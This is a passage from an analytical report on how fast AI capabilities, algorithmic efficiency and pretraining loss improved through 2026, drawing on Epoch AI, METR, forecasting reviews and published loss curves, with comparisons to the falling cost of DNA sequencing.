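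Patel and Han (2026) measured progress from model designs and from training text separately. They trained combinations of published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better text reduced the computing needed 12.0-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold.

When Patel and Han compared the 2019 design and text directly with those of 2025, they found an improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. Multiplying the separate gains from design and text would give 44-fold, so the two gains overlap, similar to the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found between components.

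Patel and Han warn that their result doesn't prove that model design matters little. Better design may have contributed mainly by making much larger training runs possible, keeping them stable and fitting them into memory, which an experiment at 10¹⁹ operations can't detect. Careful filtering probably also matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste, and Grok 4's training run was 50 million times larger than their largest. They also note that most of the collections are selections from the same crawl of the web, so this source of improvement will eventually run out unless generated text can replace it. Progress was uneven even in their own data, where the Pile, a large collection, did much worse on their benchmarks than the older and much smaller one it followed.

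The estimates differ mostly because they refer to different scales and products:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models at 2023 scale, 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold | 11 months |
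| Gundlach and colleagues | The same period, at about 10¹⁶ operations | about 20-fold | about 2.5 years |
| Patel and Han | Language models at 10¹⁹ operations, 2019–2025 | about 15-fold | 18 months |

Algorithms have improved more slowly than chips for people with small budgets, but may have improved faster than chips for the largest developers. The sequencing record has no close equivalent to this difference, because a single institute bought sequencing at one scale and published one cost.

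### Steps in families of algorithms

Older fields of computing give mixed evidence on whether average rates of improvement hide sudden jumps. Hernandez and Brown quote a 2013 survey by Katja Grace covering chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as hardware, and the improvements formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Hernandez and Brown add that Grace regarded the estimates as optimistic, because people are more likely to measure fields that are improving.

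*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covered a broader sample of 113 algorithm families, each consisting of the known algorithms for one problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform what people could do with them. An average across all the families would rise steadily, which would obscure how many had barely improved.

Matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates AI training, has improved in uneven steps. The textbook method multiplies two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and others had brought it to about 2.38 by 1990, but it barely moved for more than thirty years after that. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, which outside researchers have since re-proved. In November it released a proof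 that no method can do better and formalised the exponent in the proof checker Lean, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A forecaster who extended the recent trend in 2025 would have missed this drop, and one who now expects further drops will also be wrong, because the November proof rules out a lower exponent.

An exponent describes how a method's work grows when tables are very large, and the methods with the lowest exponents usually need far more work per step. Suppose a method needs a million times n^(9/4) operations, where the million is invented for illustration. It would beat the textbook method only for tables with more than 100 million rows, which contain 10¹⁶ numbers. The step from 2.37 to 9/4 therefore doesn't make AI training cheaper by itself. The gain is real but begins only at table sizes nobody uses, which makes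 it an extreme case of the scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Since May 2024, volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun have competed to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as fast as possible, with each improvement recorded as it happens. Because the hardware and the target stay the same, the record times form a cost curve with an unusually stable unit. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement (METR, 2026).

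| Period | Record time | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 – Jan 2025 | 45 to about 3 minutes | about 2 months |
| Jan – Jul 2025 | about 3 minutes | (almost no change) |
| Jul 2025 – Mar 2026 | about 3 to 1.43 minutes | about 7 months |
| Whole record | 45 to 1.43 minutes | about 4 months |

The average combines three phases much like those of sequencing: a collapse, a stall and then a slower decline. METR finds that the first 20 records largely applied techniques that the wider field already had, so the initial collapse was mostly catching up. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the ideas that ended the stall had not been published elsewhere. Two separate analyses put the gain in operations since GPT-2's release in 2019 at only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, close to Patel and Han's 1.57.

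A forum contributor posted a test for structural breaks that puts the most significant one at record 12, when the volunteers adopted FlexAttention, a new software tool that made training about 30% faster. The test compares training time with the number of records set so far, much as Wright's law compares cost with cumulative production. Each doubling of the number of records cut training time by about 43% before the break and about 31% after it. The exact position of the break is somewhat uncertain, because the posted summary came from an AI model and gives no margin of error. Slower learning after the easy gains is still plausible, and DNA sequencing showed the same pattern after 2011.

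METR judged that shallow and moderate improvements together produced about 21-fold of the speedrun's 31-fold gain. The clearest breakthrough, an optimiser called Muon, came in the third record, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. It is unknown whether most of the other improvements would work at that size. An idea that helps only in large runs may also look useless in a test on eight chips. A developer may therefore have to pay for a very large run to discover a better method, whereas the sequencing centres could see from small trials that the new machines were cheaper per base.

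The model of record-setting in Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* implies that about one improvement in fifty is more than ten times the size of recent ones. A forecaster would need a number like this to allow for breaks separately from ordinary years. At the speedrun's average of 3.5 records a month, it would mean one such step about every 14 months. Developers of the largest models don't publish a comparable list of improvements, so for them the one-in-fifty chance can't be turned into a rate per year.

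## AI capability scores before and after reasoning models

The switch to reasoning models happened in public. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and its main competitors had released theirs within about half a year. Outside organisations were already testing every major model, so their scores cover the period before the switch and about two years after it. NHGRI's figures similarly cover the periods before and after the switch to new sequencing machines in 2008.

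### Epoch AI's search for a break

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight ways of drawing a trend through four measures of capability.

| Measure | What it covers | Earliest forecast | Faster with reasoning models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Many benchmarks combined | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR time horizon, as a logarithm | Software tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
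| Maths index | Several mathematics benchmarks combined | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Coding problems with five attempts and no outside tools | January 2025 | No |

Epoch AI built the maths scale with a formula from educational testing. Each AI model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b and a sharpness a, and the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

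A model answers a question correctly half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty. Ability has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as they do on the ECI.

The slowest-growing of the eight curves is a single straight line, and the fastest is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. The other six are a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one break, placed where the software finds the best fit, and four curves that bend upwards smoothly.

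Epoch AI judged the curves by hindcasting. It fitted each one to the data up to an early date, forecast the later scores, then added the next observation and repeated. It mainly compared the size of the forecast errors over the following six months, a horizon it had chosen in advance. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

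Two separate lines gave the best forecasts across the three measures that sped up. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But on each measure alone, several of the smooth curves did nearly as well. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for a break at one date, and a forecast for 2028 depends a good deal on which curve is right.

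The two-line forecasts also require labeling each model as reasoning or non-reasoning, which nobody could have done before September 2024. The hindcasts therefore show which curve best describes the switch once it has begun, but they are not evidence that anyone could have predicted it from the earlier scores.

The exception, WeirdML, has two possible explanations. Its tests allow only five attempts and no tools, and developers have not trained their models for that setting. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real break.

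### Two lines in the capability index

Epoch AI later refitted the two lines to ECI scores collected up to 1 September 2026. The index rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. Each line uses only models that set a record for their kind when they came out. The reasoning line has 13 models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the other has ten, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

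Developers released both reasoning and non-reasoning models for about five months, so we can separate the jump in scores from the change in slope. On the day o1-mini appeared, the reasoning trend line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. In sequencing, the first figure from a new machine showed a jump equal to two years of progress.

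Extending the non-reasoning line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, while Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Nearly three quarters of the difference comes from the steeper slope, and the rest from the jump. The old trend would have taken about three more years to reach 162.5, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity.

The old slope of 6 points a year depends heavily on its starting point. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next record, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.5 almost a year later. A line fitted to non-reasoning models from Claude 3 Opus onwards rises by about 11 points a year. Compared with that, the reasoning models' 14 points a year would be about 30% faster, instead of more than twice as fast.

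Starting at Claude 3 Opus is somewhat unfair to critics of the old trend, because it leaves out a year in which the frontier stood still. But GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Part of the speed-up probably began in early 2024, before anyone had released a reasoning model. Epoch AI itself warns that the split is not clean. Reasoning models, more computing per answer and more reinforcement learning arrived at about the same time, but not all at once.

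### Time horizons

METR's measure gives a similar date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) determined each task's length by timing people with relevant expertise. METR first estimated that time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, doubled every seven months.

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models with a larger set of tasks. The new horizons mostly fell within the old margins of error, but the trend became steeper. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, horizons were doubling every 3.6 months (about tenfold growth a year), compared with every 7.6 months (about threefold) before 2024.

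Individual horizons became harder to measure as they grew. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers. For Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At tenfold growth a year, that interval covers 13 months of progress. The model could do nearly every task in the test, so METR had few failures to use in estimating the task length at which it would fail half the time.

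METR published a new version in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks about a work week long and that horizons double every 3.6 months. These results are third-hand, but the doubling rate matches January's. The two S-curves described in section 1 implied a near-term plateau, but none had appeared.

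The growth rate of METR's time horizons has held up better under scrutiny than the horizons themselves. METR treats the average human time for each task as exact, although some tasks have few human attempts or none that succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included that uncertainty in the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, or about four months of progress at the current rate. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people remains untested. If it did, the human times for long tasks are too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

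A doubling of the time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, while longer tasks get steadily harder. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, so leading models passed through the easier range early, when horizons were growing more slowly. On this evidence, the speed-up in ability was larger than METR's plot suggests.

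The best evidence that reasoning matters comes from testing models without it. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the length of task models can complete without first writing out any reasoning doubled only about once a year. Models that answer straight away have clearly improved much more slowly than models that work through a problem, though some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks.

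### The second speed-up, at Anthropic

A further acceleration may have begun at Anthropic in late 2025, a year after the first reasoning models. From August to October 2026, a METR team worked inside the company with access to its test results, training data and staff. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

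METR thought AI assistance probably drove most of the acceleration. Its estimate was about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra speed, a company moving at twice its old pace would have moved at about 1.2 times that pace without help from its own models. METR also found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But it judged that causes unrelated to AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, and AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training tasks on their own.

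Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. Some staff put the acceleration as high as twelvefold in informal internal polls, but METR gave these answers little weight.

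The volume of code is easier to measure than the pace of research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) used that figure in several standard economic models and found in all of them that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the result. Even if the result is right, a researcher who produces twice as much may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

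The blogger nostalgebraist has pointed out that OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic only in late 2025. The same method, adopted at different dates, could explain both speedups without any help from AI in the research. Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. The table shows each company's highest ECI score at the end of six months.

| End of | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 129.1 (GPT-4o) | 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
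| December 2024 | 142.7 (o1) | 134.3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version) |
| February 2025 | 142.7 (o1) | 141.8 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| September 2025 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 146.9 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| December 2025 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 150.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| June 2026 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |

The scores only partly fit nostalgebraist's account. OpenAI gained almost 14 points in four months when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's first reasoning model, in February 2025, scored more than 7 points above its predecessor. Anthropic then gained only 5 points in the next seven months, but more than 15 in the eight or so months after that. Late adoption explains the February 2025 jump well, but it explains the later rise only if it means that Anthropic had the method early and increased its use of it late.

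The public scores also reproduce METR's figure fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5, or 1.7 times as fast. If the calculation ends instead at Claude Opus 5, released six weeks later with a slightly lower score, the ratio falls to 1.4.

Anthropic, however, was 5 points behind OpenAI at the end of 2025, and a company that is catching up improves faster than the leaders until it reaches them. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's comparatively slow progress in the earlier period could have inflated the ratio. The frontier as a whole did not speed up a second time. The record score rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 12.5 points in the ten months after that. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of progress across the industry, the score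 should have risen much faster in the second period. METR's review does cover unreleased models and runs four months later, so the public index may lag behind.

### Whether the faster pace will last

After the change of method in sequencing, costs fell very fast for four years and then stalled. The faster pace in AI could fade in the same way if it comes from scaling up a new method that started small. For example, if a developer raised reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training compute over two years, while its total training compute grew fivefold a year, its reinforcement learning compute would grow about 35-fold a year. Once the share stopped rising, that growth could be no faster than fivefold a year. These percentages are made up, but any method that starts with a small share of the budget can grow faster than the budget only until its share stops rising.

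*METR Time Horizons* predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of spending on compute. Neither the doubling time that The Information reported in November nor the ECI up to June shows a slowdown yet. By mid-August, no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5. The trend had reached 164.5 by then, but Fable 5's score was still within the expected range.

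A steady trend over two years is weak evidence that the pace will last. In October 2009, two years after the last cost figure for Sanger sequencing, the cost of sequencing a genome had been halving about every three and a half months. It kept falling quickly, though at a slower rate, for another two years and then stalled. A forecaster could not have predicted the stall from the cost figures.

Spending on answers raises the same problem as spending on reinforcement learning. A reasoning model uses more computing on each question, and a developer can raise its score by letting it use more still. A customer might pay ten times as much for a much better answer once, but not every year. OpenAI's "Pro" versions use this extra computing, and they hold five of the 13 records on the reasoning line. In 2025 o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro each beat the ordinary version by less than half a point, but in April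 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro beat its ordinary version by 3 points. If we leave the Pro versions out and refit the line, the slope falls only from 14 to about 13 points a year, so they are not the main source of the faster pace. The ordinary versions may also use more computing than their predecessors did, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

Unlike either kind of spending, AI assistance could keep the pace rising instead of letting it settle back, because better models would help to build better ones. Yudkowsky made a similar argument to Kurzweil about chips. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. If the speed-up is mostly catch-up, Anthropic's pace should fall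 back towards the industry's in 2027. If it is mostly AI assistance, other developers with strong coding agents should also speed up that year.

### Work with answers that a computer can check

All three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

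METR tested this directly in its November update, according to Newsroom America. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither test yet has a long enough history to show whether progress on such work is slow or has only started from a low level.

Data from inside the companies give a similar impression. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete in daily use at OpenAI and Google with the length that their benchmark scores imply. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The length of tasks that models completed at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest if extended.

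Naam's benchmark-based figures are partly extrapolations, because they convert ECI scores into time horizons. Real tasks also come with unclear instructions and missing context. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate. Still, a gap of 30-fold or more is too large to explain by the conversion alone, which suggests that forecasters shouldn't treat METR's horizon as the length of an ordinary work assignment, even if its growth rate is right.

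Short reads greatly reduced the cost of one sequencing product but helped much less with the repeated parts of the genome. The gains from the shift to reasoning models may be similarly uneven, and fastest in whatever the new method can measure.

### What a point on the scale is worth

Sequencing cost has a fixed unit, dollars per genome. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI capability has no such unit. To say that progress has doubled, a forecaster needs a scale on which every point represents the same amount of capability, just as every degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. A small gain on a benchmark can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse.

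The objection matters for the change of slope on the ECI but not for the jump. All but one of the non-reasoning records lie below 137 points, and all but one of the reasoning records lie above it. If each point above 137 were worth a little under half as much as a point below it, the two lines would have the same slope, and almost no scores overlap that could be used to check this. Rescaling the points can't remove the jump, because we can measure it in time. However much each point is worth, reasoning models reached a level in September 2024 that the non-reasoning line would have reached nine months later.

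Time horizons, which use the more natural unit of human working time, also show a speed-up, although each extra hour does not add the same amount of difficulty. I find the agreement between two quite different scales more convincing evidence of acceleration than either slope alone.

### How the forecasts fared

In early 2025, forecasters had to judge from only a few reasoning models whether the faster pace was real. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table combines some of his results with two forecasts graded by others.

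| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| Time horizon at 50% success, end of 2026 | Cotra | 24 hours | About a work week by November |
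| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Pace of progress in the scenario *AI 2027* | Its authors | 100% | About 75% |

The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The forecasts were most clearly wrong in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026.

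Not every forecast underestimated AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they revised that estimate to about 75% in July. Todd expects his revenue forecast of $225 billion to prove too high, and he was right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The large underestimates were on benchmarks whose answers a computer can check, where Epoch AI found the speed-up.

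Cotra's forecast shows how extrapolating from a long record can mislead. From 2019 to 2025, AI time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, and extending that trend gave somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January she raised the forecast to 24 hours because the recent trend looked faster, but by early March she considered even that much too low.

Todd gives the same reason for his own forecasting errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would continue or progress would return to its earlier rate, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the two. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale, treating a rise from 10% to 12% as the natural next step after a rise from 2% to 4%, when steady growth on a logarithmic scale would take 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.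 He remained cautious about a further acceleration in 2026, writing in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be starting one but that it was too early to tell.

Giving weight to the slower years before reasoning models was a mistake when forecasting AI progress in 2025. But in 2011, a sequencing cost forecast that included the slow Sanger years came much closer to actual costs than one based only on the fast years. The two cases differed in how much the new method could still improve, which neither record of past progress could show. For AI in late 2026, the room for improvement depends on how much more developers can spend on reinforcement learning and on each answer, and on whether pretraining, which has also begun to improve faster, can drive progress once they can't increase that spending.

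## The 2026 change in how fast pretraining loss falls

Until November 2026, nobody outside the leading companies could say how quickly pretraining was improving, because developers kept their loss figures secret. Then Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), hoping that developers would adopt loss as a common measure for safety limits. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, and its slope changes sharply in early 2026.

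### OpenAI's record

OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A model reads a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, averaged over the text. A model scores 0.69 on a token if it gave the correct one a 50% chance, and 2.3 if it gave it 10%. GPT-3.5's average of about 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 47%.

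OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column gives scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which differ slightly from the public scores.

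| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Nov 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | Nov 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026 to the trend in log-perplexity (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR, 2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate and takes less than eight months at the new one. The fit excludes the unreleased model. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten,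 according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

The slow line before February 2026 averages over an uneven history. Loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss then hardly changed up to GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model with a loss of 0.876, but OpenAI's next models went back to about 0.90, and the company did not clearly beat GPT-4.5 until 2026.

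The envelope curve looks much straighter. The record low loss fell by about 0.05 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The second figure averages a stall of about a year and a steep fall, so the rate did change in 2026. But much of the sevenfold ratio comes from how little the models of 2023 to 2025 improved.

The 13 models also provide fewer than 13 independent observations. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built both on one pretrained model. The steep line is based on nine months of data from a single company.

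### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

The scaling law for loss has the same form as the curves for LSTMs and transformers in section 7:

L = L_min + a · C^(−α)

where L_min is the irreducible minimum, and a and α are constants. C here means *effective* compute, the number of operations multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it grows when developers buy more chips and also when they find better methods.

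As an invented example, suppose the minimum loss is 0.50, the exponent α is 0.1 and a developer's current loss is 0.90. A tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the part of the loss above the minimum by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the loss goes from 0.90 to 0.82, 0.75 and then 0.70, with yearly falls of 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05. Steady exponential growth in effective compute therefore produces a flattening loss curve, even with no change of method.

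By the same formula, OpenAI's two slopes are unusual. If METR's steeper line is traced back from GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss in February 2026 was about 0.88. Going from 0.88 to 0.761 in nine months would take about 40 times as much effective compute, while the earlier fall of 0.022 a year would take less than a doubling each year. These estimates depend on the assumed minimum loss. If it were 0.30, a tenfold increase would explain the fast period, but the slow one would still need less than a doubling a year.

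Any explanation of the 2026 bend therefore also has to account for the slow years before it, which are at least as puzzling as the fast ones. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. That should have cut OpenAI's loss by about 0.09 a year, four times the actual rate, given a starting loss of 0.90 and a minimum of 0.50.

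### Four explanations

The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI fell behind in pretraining and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites reports that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model nicknamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements, and then did several successively larger runs with the computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

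A large enough backlog is plausible. Two years of fivefold annual growth in computing give a factor of 25, and two years of efficiency gains at the rate above give a factor of eight. Together they would make a 200-fold backlog, more than the 40-fold increase needed under the power law. Once OpenAI had used it up, effective compute would return to growing about 14-fold a year. The loss would then fall from 0.732 by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 a year, depending on whether the minimum is 0.50 or 0.30. That is much slower than in 2026 but still faster than in earlier years.

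New pretraining methods could also have caused the bend. OpenAI has not announced one that would explain it, and in his post Pachocki puts a possible "avalanche" of fundamental advances in 2027, after the bend. If a new method is responsible, the steep fall could last as long as the method has room to improve, as the steep fall in sequencing costs did for four years. Rivals would see a similar fall when they adopted the method.

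AI systems might instead have sped up the research. OpenAI's researchers use them heavily. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) summarises company data in which researchers' use of AI coding tools had grown by about 900% since July 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Both facts count against AI help as the main cause of the February bend, because the surge in use came months after it and pretraining research depends on running experiments. AI help could still keep the slope steep, or steepen it, in 2027.

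The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may instead be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small, and that its published losses may not correct for a change of *tokeniser*, the program that cuts text into tokens.

The tokeniser changed with GPT-4o. If the new one split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and an equally good model would have a loss per token about 5% higher. The curve would then understate the improvement in 2024 by about 0.045, and correcting for this would reduce METR's ratio from about seven to about four. The bend would be weaker but would remain, because the tokeniser changed nearly two years before it. The small sample is also an unlikely cause, because every model was tested on the same code and random errors would scatter the points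 instead of lowering them one after another.

A more serious objection is that newer models may have trained on more code, which would make loss on code fall faster than loss on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides an indirect check on open-weight models. After correcting for tokenisers, Ivanov found that losses on web text, code and miscellaneous data correlated strongly, and that the choice among the three mixtures made little difference to how well loss predicted capability. Whether the same holds for OpenAI's unpublished training mix is unknown.

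Developers can also change a model's loss without making the finished model better or worse. 机器之心's account of Anthropic's reply to OpenAI gives as examples adjustments to the last stage of pretraining, extra training objectives, and a mismatch between the formats of the training data and the test. Such choices could explain a difference of a few hundredths between two models, but they probably don't explain a fall of more than 0.1 over several models.

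The explanations differ in what they predict for 2027:

| Explanation | OpenAI's loss in 2027 | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed research and unused compute | Falls by 0.05 to 0.10 a year after the backlog runs out | Companies that never stalled have a smaller bend |
| New pretraining methods | Stays on the steep line, then stalls | Rivals' loss drops when they adopt the methods |
| AI help with research | Stays on the steep line or falls faster still | Companies with strong coding agents speed up too |
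| Measurement artefact | Depends on the test text | The bend shrinks on other text |

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own losses on 4 December 2026, which allows a partial check of these predictions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes as the company's chief science officer and responds directly to Pachocki. 机器之心 lists the figures model by model:

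| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | Mar 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Aug 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Sep 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
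| Unreleased model | Nov 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss values are a third of OpenAI's, but only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company uses its own test data and units.

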